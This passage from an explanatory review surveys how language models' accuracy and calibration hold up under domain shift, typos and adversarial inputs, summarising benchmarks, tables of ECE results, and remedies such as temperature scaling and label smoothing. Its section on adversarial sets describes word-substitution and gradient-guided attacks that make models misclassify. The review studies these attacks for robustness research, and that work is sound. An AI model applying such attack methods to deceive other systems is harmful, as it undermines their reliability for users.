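| | RoBERTa | 91.1 → 86.7 | 2.33 → 9.55 |
| SWAG → HellaSWAG | ESIM | 52.1 → 32.1 | 7.01 → 19.57 |
| | BERT | 79.4 → 34.5 | 2.49 → 12.62 |
| | RoBERTa | 82.5 → 41.7 | 1.76 → 11.93 |

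RoBERTa's ECE rose almost sevenfold between SWAG and HellaSWAG, but the model also became much less confident. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, because ECE adds up the gaps in the bins without letting positive and negative gaps cancel. RoBERTa's average confidence was therefore at least 80.7% on SWAG and at most 53.6% on HellaSWAG. It fell by at least 27 points while accuracy fell by 41, so users would have had a real but probably inadequate warning.

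The result on the tweets was the opposite. RoBERTa lost only 4 points of accuracy, but its ECE quadrupled. If all of that calibration error was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 96%, higher than it can have been on the Quora questions. A small drop in accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that the confidences are still usable.

Pretraining improved calibration on two of the three pairs, but on the tweets both pretrained models had a slightly higher ECE than ESIM. A later section covers Desai and Durrett's tests of label smoothing and temperature scaling.

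### Pretraining and model size

Hendrycks and colleagues measured accuracy under shift for 13 models, comparing older designs with pretrained Transformers (the type of network used in BERT and Llama). Pretraining sometimes helped a great deal. In one task, models rated how similar two sentences are and were scored by the correlation with human ratings, times 100. When the test moved from one set of captions to another, an LSTM fell from 75.7 to 38.3, while RoBERTa stayed at 94. But RoBERTa also fell on news text, from 91.3 to 75.5.

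It is not clear why pretrained models hold up better under domain shift. They are more accurate to begin with, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that higher accuracy does not reliably narrow the gap between original and shifted data. The amount of text does not fully explain the advantage either, since BERT was trained on about 3 billion tokens, while the word vectors in some of the weaker models came from 840 billion. RoBERTa did better than BERT-large, which suggests that larger and more varied pretraining data help when the design is the same. The advantage may not extend to noise. *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) found pretrained models less robust than older ones when part of the data was noisy.

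Larger models did not have smaller gaps in these tests. BERT-large lost 5.3 points between SST-2 and IMDb, and BERT-base lost 4.4. Dan and Roth (2021), in *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration*, looked at the other end of the range, with models from 4 million parameters up to BERT-base, and measured calibration as well. They fine-tuned them all on SNLI:

| Model | Layers | SNLI accuracy (%) | SNLI ECE | MNLI accuracy (%) | MNLI ECE |
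|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 2 | 82.1 | 2.61 | 47.7 | 19.64 |
| BERT-mini | 4 | 86.7 | 3.64 | 56.6 | 15.61 |
| BERT-small | 4 | 87.2 | 3.63 | 57.6 | 14.55 |
| BERT-medium | 8 | 88.7 | 4.46 | 63.1 | 15.43 |
| ALBERT | 12 | 89.1 | 0.86 | 67.1 | 8.36 |
| BERT-base | 12 | 89.3 | 2.70 | 69.9 | 7.25 |

On SNLI the smallest model is as well calibrated as BERT-base, but on MNLI its ECE is almost three times as high. A developer who checked only the original test set would miss this difference. ALBERT reuses the same weights in all its layers and has only 12 million parameters, yet it comes close to BERT-base, so the number or width of the layers may matter more than the parameter count. The effect of size is also much weaker on tweets, where ECE ranges only from 7.6 to 10.0 points.

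These results are consistent with those of Hendrycks and colleagues, who compared larger models and measured only accuracy. Shrinking a model far below BERT-base seems to harm calibration under shift, but going from BERT-base to BERT-large did little to improve robustness.

### Decoder-only models

Current work mostly fine-tunes decoder-only models with LoRA. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on OpenBookQA and tested it on four other sets of science questions. With ordinary LoRA the results were:

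| Test set | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 87.9 | 9.77 | 0.61 |
| ARC-Easy | 86.8 | 10.78 | 0.72 |
| ARC-Challenge | 81.5 | 14.45 | 1.07 |
| MMLU college chemistry | 45.8 | 32.46 | 1.91 |
| MMLU college physics | 42.4 | 38.41 | 2.25 |

Zhang and colleagues call the ARC sets a small shift and the college subjects a large one. On the college subjects, the NLL is well above 1.39, the score a model would get by assigning 25% to each of four options. The two MMLU sets have only about 100 questions each, so the ECE values are uncertain, but sampling noise can't explain calibration errors this large.

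If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 98% on OpenBookQA and 78% on college chemistry. Confidence would therefore have fallen by 19 percentage points between the two, while accuracy fell by 42.

A much larger model does not by itself solve the problem, then, although these ECE values are not directly comparable with RoBERTa's.

### How much of the loss comes from the shift?

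Most papers compare a model's result on the shifted test set with its result on the original one. Koh and colleagues point out that this comparison mixes the effect of the shift with any difference in difficulty between the two test sets. If the shifted questions are harder, a model would do worse on them even after training on that domain. Keeping the test set fixed and changing the training data isolates the effect of the shift.

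In Hendrycks and colleagues' tests on news articles, BERT-base trained on CNN answered 53.2% of questions about CNN articles correctly, but only 46.7% of those about Daily Mail articles, an apparent loss of 6.5 points. A model trained on the Daily Mail reached only 48.2% on the same Daily Mail questions, so the shift itself accounted for 1.5 points of the loss. For SST-2 and IMDb, the same comparison leaves the loss almost unchanged, at 4.3 points in both directions.

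Dan and Roth, and Zhang and colleagues, also fine-tuned models on some of the datasets that served as shifted tests, which allows the same check for ECE:

| Model and pair | Original test set | Shifted test set | Shifted test set, after fine-tuning on that domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, SNLI → MNLI | 2.61 | 19.64 | 3.61 |
| BERT-base, SNLI → MNLI | 2.70 | 7.25 | 4.72 |
| BERT-base, QQP → TwitterPPDB | 1.54 | 7.59 | 5.73 |
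| Llama 3.1, OpenBookQA → ARC-Easy | 9.77 | 10.78 | 7.00 |
| Llama 3.1, OpenBookQA → ARC-Challenge | 9.77 | 14.45 | 16.35 |

For BERT-tiny, nearly all of the rise in ECE is due to the shift. For BERT-base on tweets, ECE appears to rise by 6 points, but a model fine-tuned on tweets has an ECE less than 2 points lower. On ARC-Challenge, Llama 3.1 was slightly better calibrated after fine-tuning on OpenBookQA than after fine-tuning on ARC-Challenge itself. The usual comparison can also understate the effect of the shift. On ARC-Easy it shows a rise of 1 point, while the fixed test set shows a rise of almost 4.

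The check is imperfect because the training sets differ in size. TwitterPPDB has about 47,000 training examples and QQP has about 364,000, and a small training set can itself cause overconfidence. Koh and colleagues suggest replacing part of the original training data with examples from the new domain, so that the total stays about the same, but few papers on calibration do this.

### Results on one shift may not predict another

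Accuracy on the original data partly predicts accuracy under shift. Yuan and colleagues varied model size, training time and the amount of data. For sentiment analysis, accuracy under shift rose linearly with accuracy on the original data. For question answering, it rose slowly at first and then quickly. When they fine-tuned on MNLI and tested on ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool models, it fell and then rose. This last pattern may not mean much, because all the ANLI results were close to the 33% expected from guessing.

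A regulariser that helps on one shifted test set might have no effect on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined whether results on different shifted test sets agree. They fine-tuned two families of decoder-only models, OPT and OLMo 2, on 128 examples from SNLI or MNLI and tested them repeatedly during training on seven other datasets.

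A model's scores on two shifted test sets could rise together merely because the model is getting better at the task in general. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues predicted each of these scores from the original-domain score at the same point in training, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score. They checked whether the resulting differences moved together for each pair of test sets and found no overall pattern. The differences for a given pair could move together in one model but not in another, and they were no more likely to do so in larger models.

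The final accuracies, after fine-tuning on SNLI, also depend heavily on the test set:

| Test set | OPT, 30 billion parameters | OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (original) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail (science questions) | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| PAWS (pairs that share most of their words) | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT and OLMo 2 appear equally robust on MNLI, but OPT leads by 16 points on SciTail and OLMo 2 leads by 20 on PAWS. The study measures only accuracy, on one task with very small training sets, so it leaves open whether calibration results agree better across test sets. Until someone tests that, an improvement in ECE on a single pair of training and test datasets is weak evidence of an improvement under shift in general.

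### Pretraining data and label conventions

A model may have seen a shifted test set during pretraining, even if the set was not used in fine-tuning. Most of these datasets have been on the web for years, and large models are trained on huge amounts of web data. If a model has seen the test questions with their answers, its accuracy will be too high and the shift will look milder than it is. Yuan and colleagues conclude that only data published after pretraining ended are certain to be new. Boglioni and colleagues tried two methods of detecting test data in OPT and OLMo 2, but most results were inconclusive.

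Another problem is that two datasets may use the same label names differently. Quora's pairs are questions with the same meaning, while TwitterPPDB draws its paraphrases from tweets that link to the same page. In Amazon reviews, "neutral" probably reflects a middling star rating from the reviewer, whereas for tweets it is an annotator's judgement. IMDb has no neutral reviews, which may be one reason the Amazon model did so well on it.

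Such differences can make a model look overconfident. Suppose a two-label model is perfectly calibrated on the labelling conventions of its training data and gives every answer 90% confidence. If the new dataset's annotators would label a random tenth of the cases the other way, the measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, which gives an ECE of 8 points. Several of the errors reported above are about this size. The human score of 81.3 on GLUE-X also suggests that ambiguous examples or unfamiliar conventions cause part of the models' drop in performance there.

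### Shift in real user prompts

Dataset pairs only approximate the shift that occurs when a model is in use. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied shift in real use with WildChat, a collection of a million requests that people sent to OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. They grouped the English prompts by date, type of user and location, and fine-tuned Llama 3 and two sizes of Qwen2.5 on the prompts and responses of one group. For each test, they also trained a reference model on data that included the test prompts' own group. They used GPT-4o to judge which of the two models gave the better response. This design keeps the test set fixed, as Koh and colleagues recommend.

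Seegmiller and Preum measured domain shift with MAUVE, a score that is near 1 when two collections of text are alike and near 0 when they are very different. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other.

| Groups differ by | MAUVE | Shifted model loses | Shifted model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

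The remaining comparisons were mostly ties. With shifts over time, losses increased as the gap between training and test prompts widened. Across the three kinds of shift, MAUVE similarity did not predict how often losses occurred. Prompts from different types of user were more alike than prompts from different periods, yet losses were twice as frequent with shifts between user types.

The test design may explain part of this. In the tests over time, the reference model's training data covered the shifted model's months as well as later ones, so the two models trained on similar data. In the other tests, their training data came from separate groups. Seegmiller and Preum also noticed that heavy users send the same template repeatedly, so the reference model may have trained on near copies of some test prompts, which would exaggerate its advantage.

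A loss rate of 88% measures how often the judge preferred the other response, but not how much better that response was. The study also did not measure confidence, so it is still unknown whether models become less confident when real users' requests change.

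## How are noisy and adversarial inputs tested, and how do models fare?

A noise test compares a model's results on an ordinary test set with its results on a damaged copy. Because each damaged question is paired with its original, a difference in results can't come from a harder set of questions, as it often does in tests of domain shift. The comparison works only if the damage leaves the correct answers unchanged, and much of the effort in building these tests goes into making sure of this.

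Light noise usually lowers current models' accuracy by a few points, and heavy noise by much more. The effect on calibration is less clear, because most studies measure only accuracy. The recent studies also mostly test general-purpose models without fine-tuning them for the task.

### Kinds of corruption

The clean sentence in these examples is "The café doesn't open until ten."

| Corruption | What it does | Result |
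|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Adds a small random number to every entry of each token's vector | The text looks the same |
| Unknown symbol | Replaces tokens with a placeholder, shown here as ▢ | The café doesn't ▢ until ten. |
| Keyboard typo | Replaces, adds, drops or swaps letters | The café doesn't opem until ten. |
| Scanning error | Confuses characters of similar shape | The café doesn't 0pen unti1 ten. |
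| Dropped marks | Removes accents, apostrophes or punctuation | The cafe doesnt open until ten |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the sentence | The café stays closed until ten. |

Researchers can vary the amount of Gaussian noise continuously, which makes it convenient for studying a network's sensitivity, but it does not correspond to text a user could type. Jukić and Šnajder (2024), in *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models*, tested fine-tuned OPT and Llama 2 models with both perturbed vectors and corrupted tokens. A later section covers their results.

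Small typos can do disproportionate damage because they change the sequence of tokens a model receives. A common word such as "open" is usually a single token, but "opem" may break into fragments that rarely occurred together in pretraining.

### Severity levels

Most noise tests increase the damage in steps. *Noise-Response Calibration* (2026) gives a simple version: its procedure sets a severity α between 0 and 1 and damages each token with probability

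p(α) = α × p_max.

With p_max at 0.4 and α at 0.5, the program corrupts about 10 tokens in a 50-token review. For each one, it picks an operation at random, such as dropping the word, swapping two neighbouring letters or replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard.

There is no common scale for the severity of text noise. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) treats typos in 10% of words as heavy damage. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 10% as its lightest level, followed by 40% and 70%. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) gives each word a 50% chance of a typo by default.

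A reported typo rate also means little unless the paper says whether it is per character or per word. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies random character replacement at a rate per character. At 5%, this changes about 23% of five-letter words, so it is far harsher than a 5% rate per word.

### Does the correct label survive?

A single edit can change the answer to a question, for example by turning "not" into "now", so test builders protect certain words. Zhao and colleagues left numbers unedited, whether written as digits or as words. Yu and colleagues, working in French, also excluded edits that produce another common word, such as dropping the apostrophe from "d'eux" (of them), which gives "deux" (two).

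Rules of this kind miss some cases, so Yu and colleagues added a review. Two language models screened every altered input. Three people with good French then checked a random 5% of the items, along with 26 for which one model's check had failed or given no valid result. On the random sample, all three gave the same verdict on 98% of the altered inputs before any discussion. The review led the team to replace only four of the 4,200 items.

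Romanou and colleagues examined the four kinds of edit most likely to destroy meaning: typos, deleted function words, and merged or split words. GPT-5 judged that only 5 of 2,400 altered questions had lost crucial information, for example because an edit broke up "greater than". Human experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 on 94% of it. Because GPT-5 flagged so few questions, most disagreements were probably over questions that the experts considered damaged. The true share of damaged questions may therefore be several percent, and some of the study's accuracy losses may come from questions that no longer have the same answer.

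Severe corruption causes the same problem in image research. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the strongest of five levels of image corruption because that level often hides the object the model should recognise.

### What the main suites contain

| Suite | Contents | Source of the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| CheckList (2020) | Small tests of separate abilities, such as handling negation or tolerating typos | Templates and automatic edits |
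| TextFlint (2021) | General edits such as typos, and edits designed for particular tasks | Automatic edits |
| NL-Augmenter (2021) | More than 100 text transformations from many contributors | Automatic edits |
| AdvGLUE (2021) | Adversarial versions of tasks from GLUE | Attack programs, with human checks |
| ANLI (2020) | Sentence pairs in three rounds of increasing difficulty | People trying to fool a model |
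| HANS (2019) | Sentence pairs whose shared words suggest the wrong answer | Templates |
| MULTYPO (2025) | Typos based on the keyboard layouts of 12 languages | Automatic edits |
| Brittlebench (2026) | Word-level edits, padding, added context and paraphrases, applied to eight existing benchmarks | Automatic edits, with paraphrases by GPT-4o |

CheckList adapts its approach from software testing. Some of its tests require a particular answer, while others require only that the answer stay the same after a harmless edit, such as a typo or a changed city name in a hotel review. The tests of the second kind need no labels.

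Zhao and colleagues built MULTYPO, a typo generator. It favours longer words and letters towards the end of a word, where people make more mistakes, and then replaces, inserts or deletes a character, or swaps two. Replacements come from neighbouring keys. Swaps involve only letters that a touch typist types with different hands, because real swaps tend to happen when one hand runs ahead of the other. Volunteers and paid participants judged 10 of 15 English sentences with these typos to be natural, compared with 4.8 of 15 with typos generated without regard to keyboard layout.

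This realism affects the results. At a 70% typo rate, a small Gemma 3 model solved 38.8% of a set of maths problems with MULTYPO's errors, but only 12.0% with errors generated without regard to keyboard layout. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models cope better with realistic typos because they met similar ones in pretraining. If so, tests with random character noise overstate the harm from ordinary users' typos.

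Text has no agreed benchmark comparable to ImageNet-C, the standard test of corrupted images. ImageNet-C applies 19 types of corruption at five levels each, with 50,000 images per type and level (*Exploring Corruption Robustness*, 2021), so laboratories that use it can compare their results directly. *Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions* (2020) attempted a text version, but later studies have kept choosing their own edits, rates and tasks. The closest in form to ImageNet-C is the benchmark in *Transferable Post-hoc Calibration on Pretrained Transformers in Noisy Text Classification* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2023), which applies four types of noise at five intensities to three classification datasets.

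Most suites also apply one kind of damage at a time, although real messages often combine several. *TESTNAV* (2026) points out that ImageNet-C and CheckList both have this limitation. When Romanou and colleagues applied two edits in succession to questions for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, some pairs lowered its accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either edit alone.

### How adversarial sets are built

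A typical word-substitution attack first finds the words that matter most to the model's answer by deleting each word in turn and recording how far the probability of the correct label falls. Starting with the most important word, it replaces each one with the synonym that lowers that probability most, until the answer changes or there are no words left to try. Filters reject substitutes that break the grammar or seem to change the meaning.

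Chan and colleagues found that edits chosen to increase a model's loss were more disruptive than random edits in all six GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models they tested. For each chosen edit, they used the model's gradients (the slopes of its loss) to shortlist 50 replacement tokens, then kept the one that increased the loss most. The control put random tokens in the same positions. The attack did not have to preserve meaning, so the result shows how powerful the search is more than how dangerous a realistic attack would be.

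The filters meant to preserve meaning are unreliable. AdvGLUE found that around 90% of the examples from existing attack programs either changed the meaning or misled human annotators too, so it added human checks. Without such checks, an attack can make a model look much less robust than it is.

Human writers can make changes that go well beyond synonyms. For ANLI, each writer received a passage and a target label, and tried to write a sentence that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. Other people verified the successful attempts. The developers then trained a stronger model, and the writers started again. Because the writers targeted BERT and RoBERTa models, ANLI concentrates on these models' weaknesses and may miss those of newer models.

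HANS uses templates that exploit a common shortcut and do not target any particular model. The shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another if it reuses the same words, which tends to work in most ordinary sentence pairs. A model relying on it would wrongly infer "The banker slept" from "The lawyer near the banker slept". In 2019, BERT fine-tuned on MNLI got most of these misleading pairs wrong.

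### The French benchmark of October 2026

Yu and colleagues measured both accuracy and the quality of the probabilities on the same noisy inputs. Their benchmark has 4,200 triplets, each containing an original French input, a lightly altered version, and a heavily altered version that includes all the light edits plus more.

The inputs come from seven tasks:

- rating product reviews
- deciding whether one sentence follows from another
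- reading comprehension
- continuing a text sensibly
- mathematics
- choosing the more moral action
- deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences.

For each task, 200 triplets omit apostrophes, 200 drop accents and 200 contain keyboard typos. Light alteration affects 5% of words and heavy alteration affects 10%. These rates are halved for apostrophes because fewer French words contain them.

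The six models, from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, answered zero-shot, meaning that Yu and colleagues neither fine-tuned them for the tasks nor showed them solved examples. Confidence came from the probabilities of the option letters. These are the results on the 3,360 test triplets, in the order original / light / heavy:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
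| Qwen3, 8B | 73.96 / 73.18 / 72.17 | 4.67 / 4.88 / 5.61 | 0.370 / 0.379 / 0.388 | 0.654 / 0.668 / 0.681 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 78.39 / 78.01 / 77.08 | 6.49 / 5.82 / 6.02 | 0.314 / 0.318 / 0.323 | 0.571 / 0.579 / 0.589 |
| Qwen3, 32B | 80.65 / 80.48 / 79.97 | 3.77 / 4.20 / 4.57 | 0.276 / 0.283 / 0.289 | 0.506 / 0.520 / 0.529 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 62.41 / 61.67 / 61.07 | 23.95 / 24.09 / 24.19 | 0.597 / 0.603 / 0.608 | 1.123 / 1.127 / 1.130 |
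| Gemma 3, 12B | 75.86 / 75.68 / 74.70 | 16.41 / 16.17 / 16.76 | 0.394 / 0.399 / 0.407 | 0.789 / 0.796 / 0.806 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 78.66 / 78.07 / 78.04 | 16.44 / 16.69 / 16.63 | 0.368 / 0.377 / 0.379 | 0.873 / 0.891 / 0.897 |

B stands for billions of parameters, and the Brier scores sum over all labels.

Heavy alteration lowered accuracy by 0.63 to 1.79 points. The Brier score and NLL worsened at every step in every model, while ECE rose in some cases and fell in others. The effects are small. After a correction for multiple comparisons, none of the changes in the Gemma models was statistically significant, although those in accuracy, Brier score and NLL were all in the same direction. The difference in ECE between the two families is many times larger than any change the noise caused.

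ECE can stay almost flat while the proper scores worsen because noise makes some answers wrong without changing the overall balance between confidence and accuracy. ECE can also hide changes within a range of confidence. When the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was 40–50% confident, its average confidence was about 46% on both the original and the heavily altered inputs, but its accuracy fell from 51% to 34%. Mild underconfidence in that range became clear overconfidence, yet overall ECE fell by half a point.

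Averages over the three kinds of alteration understate the effect of typos. Heavy typos reduced the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy by 4.0 points, while missing accents at the same rate reduced it by 0.6. Typos lowered its accuracy by 8 points when it judged whether one sentence follows from another, but by only about 1 point in reading comprehension. Each of these task results is based on 160 questions, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain.

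Most of the right answers that became wrong were on questions where the model had been undecided between two options. These changes were most common in the quarter of questions with the smallest gap in probability between the top two answers. The model's confidence on clean text therefore gives some indication of which answers a typo might change.

Correcting the text with a rule-based spelling and grammar checker before the model read it also helped, recovering between 0.21 and 0.92 points of accuracy on the heavily altered inputs. Yu and colleagues also found that a calibration correction fitted on clean text still worked on altered text.

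### Typos compared with a misleading shortcut

Spelling noise may harm calibration less than correctly spelled sentences that exploit a shortcut. Delaunay's November 2026 audit, *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested five models that return probabilities for a list of options instead of writing text. Their developers had fine-tuned them from Qwen3.5 for general decision-making. The audit used 300 sentence pairs from e-SNLI, an annotated version of SNLI, and 300 from HANS, with half as many for the largest model.

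| Model | Ordinary pairs: accuracy (%) | Ordinary pairs: ECE | HANS: accuracy (%) | HANS: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tev1, 0.8B | 86.3 | 3.7 | 66.3 | 21.3 |
| Tev1, 4B | 93.3 | 2.9 | 93.3 | 3.0 |
| Nimble, 9B | 93.7 | 2.4 | 89.3 | 8.7 |
| Clef-Flash, 9B | 88.3 | 6.9 | 92.3 | 7.5 |
| Clef, 27B | 92.7 | 4.9 | 94.0 | 3.2 |

The smallest model was well calibrated on ordinary pairs, but on HANS its average confidence was 88% at an accuracy of 66%. Typos in 20% of the content words of the ordinary pairs reduced its accuracy by 10 points but raised its ECE by only 3 points (95% confidence interval −2 to 9). The shortcut that HANS tests clearly hurt this model's calibration more than heavy typos did.

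Delaunay concludes that shortcuts matter more than surface noise at every model size, but the table supports this less well for the larger models. For the 4-billion-parameter Tev1 and the largest Clef, ECE on HANS was about the same as on ordinary pairs or lower, though the samples were small. Of the four larger models, only Nimble shows a substantial rise.

Typos and shortcuts can also interact. When the smallest model answered HANS as a yes-or-no question, typos slightly lowered its ECE, perhaps because misspelled words no longer matched, weakening the shortcut. The interval around this change includes zero, but lower ECE under noise still need not mean that a model handles noise well.

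The audit also shows that measured calibration can depend heavily on how a model's confidence is obtained. For comparison, Delaunay tested an 8-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on HANS. Its ECE was 14.4 points when the probabilities came from the option tokens and 37.8 when the model wrote out its own probabilities.

### Do size and clean accuracy predict robustness?

Larger models in the same family usually lose less accuracy to typos, but the advantage is modest. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 models with three solved examples in each prompt. This table gives the relative loss in score at a 10% typo rate, for the versions with instruction-tuning:

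| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1B, 4B, 12B) | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo 2 (1B, 7B, 13B) | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3 (1.7B, 4B, 8B) | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

Larger models were more robust in the Gemma and OLMo families, but not in Qwen. Instruction-tuning raised scores on clean text without making the models more robust, and in some cases the tuned model lost more points than its pretrained version. Scores fell most on multi-step mathematics and comparatively little on judging whether one sentence follows from another. That last result is hard to reconcile with the 8-point loss in the French benchmark, so rankings of tasks by robustness may not hold across studies.

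Even the largest models that Romanou and colleagues tested lost accuracy when words in the input were edited. They took the most harmful word-level edit for each of six multiple-choice benchmarks and averaged the losses. Qwen3 lost 9.3 points at 4 billion parameters and 7.5 at 32 billion. Two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, lost 6.5 and 9.3 points, although GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Letting Claude reason in writing before it answered improved its accuracy, but its average loss across three harmful word-level edits fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

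Some edits that didn't change a question's meaning lowered scores more than typos did. Adding extra quotation marks, spaces or blank lines lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's average score by up to 21.6 points, but Claude's by only 1.9. Paraphrasing lowered most models' scores by less than 1 point. The paraphrases may have been an easy test, because GPT-4o wrote them and could have made the questions clearer.

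The evidence that size helps is even weaker for predicted probabilities than for accuracy. In the French benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 lost half as much accuracy as the 14-billion-parameter one, but its NLL rose by more (0.023 against 0.018). Gemma's two larger models show the same pattern. A larger model may make fewer new mistakes under noise but assign less probability to the correct answer on the mistakes it does make.

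High accuracy on clean text does not guarantee robustness. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, asked 41 models to match each of 500 voice-assistant requests to one of 60 purposes. The most accurate model on clean text, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2, scored 71.8% and lost 11.7 points when typos were added. A Qwen2.5 model of the same size scored 62.4% and lost 1.3 points, which made it slightly more accurate than the Qwen2 model on text with typos. The study used one random set of typos, so the exact figures could change with another.

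In the same study, converting the requests to lower case had no effect on any of the 28 models that were reasonably accurate to begin with. An effect of exactly zero suggests that the requests were already in lower case, as transcripts of speech often are, so the result is probably weak evidence about text where capital letters carry information.

Noise can also change how models rank on a leaderboard. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, a single kind of edit changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. A developer who expects messy input has to test candidate models on it.

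### Few studies measure calibration after fine-tuning

Very few studies fine-tune a model for a task, test it on noisy inputs and measure its calibration. Zhang, Yao and colleagues called such research rare in 2023, and it still is. Yu and colleagues compare their work with eight earlier benchmarks and studies, of which only the one by Zhang, Yao and colleagues evaluates predicted probabilities.

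Gasparin and Detommaso (2024), in *Distance-aware Calibration for Pre-trained Language Models*, also studied text classifiers and noted that simple corrections applied after training are not robust to shifts caused by spelling mistakes. Both studies propose better corrections, so their results are more relevant to repairing the probabilities than to understanding how fine-tuning affects them.

None of the newer typo studies measured the calibration of task-fine-tuned models on noisy text. Ganesh and colleagues measured calibration only on clean text, and Zhao and colleagues and Romanou and colleagues did not measure it at all. The French benchmark measured it on noisy text, but for models without task fine-tuning. The small changes in ECE it found may therefore not apply to a classifier that became badly overconfident when fine-tuned with LoRA on a small dataset.

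## Do temperature scaling, softened labels and confidence penalties help?

The simplest remedies for overconfidence lower a model's confidence directly, either after fine-tuning or through the training loss. They can work very well, but only if they lower confidence by about as much as the model is overconfident on the text it is used on. A setting that suits either the original or the shifted data can therefore fail on the other.

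### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's logits by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)).

Temperatures above 1 lower the model's confidence, and temperatures below 1 raise it. With logits of 2 and 0, for example, confidence is 88% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 2. The largest logit stays the largest, so the answers and accuracy do not change.

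Guo and colleagues, who proposed the method for calibration, choose T by minimising NLL on labelled examples held out from training. The search covers one number and takes a fraction of a second. In their tests on older networks, temperature scaling cut ECE from 6.6 to 1.8 points on film reviews and from 8.0 to 4.1 on newsgroup posts. More flexible corrections did not do better overall. One that mixed all the logits through a full matrix overfitted the held-out newsgroup posts and raised ECE to 9.1.

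A single temperature can be enough because cross-entropy training tends to inflate all the logits together, and dividing them by a common factor undoes this. The temperature must be fitted on held-out examples because, when a network classifies its whole training set correctly, raising its confidence always lowers the loss on that set.

Temperature scaling also compares well with corrections that need more compute. *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2022) tested four corrections, including averaging the predictions of five separately fine-tuned models, on five kinds of encoder. Temperature scaling reduced ECE the most, so a regulariser is worth using for calibration alone only if it improves calibration more than temperature scaling does.

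Temperature scaling has limits even without a shift. In a two-label task it cannot change the ranking of answers by confidence, so AUROC and the risk-coverage curve stay the same. Weaknesses in the held-out labels also affect the fitted temperature. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) examined examples on which human annotators disagree. In all nine configurations tested, a temperature fitted to single labels left a gap between the model's probabilities and the spread of human judgements. The gap was about thirty times as large for language as for images.

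### Three losses that hold confidence down

The alternatives change the loss during fine-tuning, so that training no longer rewards ever larger logits.

**Label smoothing** changes the target. The correct label gets 1 − α instead of 1, and the other labels share α equally. With these targets written as qₖ, the loss is

−Σₖ qₖ log pₖ.

With three labels and α = 0.1, the targets are 90%, 5% and 5%, and the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match them, so going above 90% confidence on a training example increases the loss. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) uses a version that spreads the 10% over all the labels, including the correct one, so its targets would be 93.3%, 3.3% and 3.3%.

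**The entropy penalty** leaves the labels alone and rewards spread-out predictions. Entropy, H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when every label has the same. *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (2017) subtracts it from the loss:

−log p − βH,

where p is the probability of the correct label and β sets the strength.

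**Focal loss** gives less weight to examples that the model already gets right with high confidence:

−(1 − p)^γ log p.

With γ = 0, focal loss is ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 3 in a two-label task, the gradient pushing the logits apart for an example at p = 0.9 is about 260 times smaller than under cross-entropy. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) gives a lower bound on focal loss that contains −γH, which links focal loss to the entropy penalty.

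The three losses differ in where they would take a model that could fit them perfectly. This table gives the best probability of "positive" in a two-label task, first for a review that every reader calls positive and then for one that 70% of readers call positive:

| Loss | Everyone says positive | 70% say positive |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 70% |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 90% | 66% |
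| Entropy penalty, β = 0.5 | 90% | 64% |
| Focal loss, γ = 3 | 100% | 56% |

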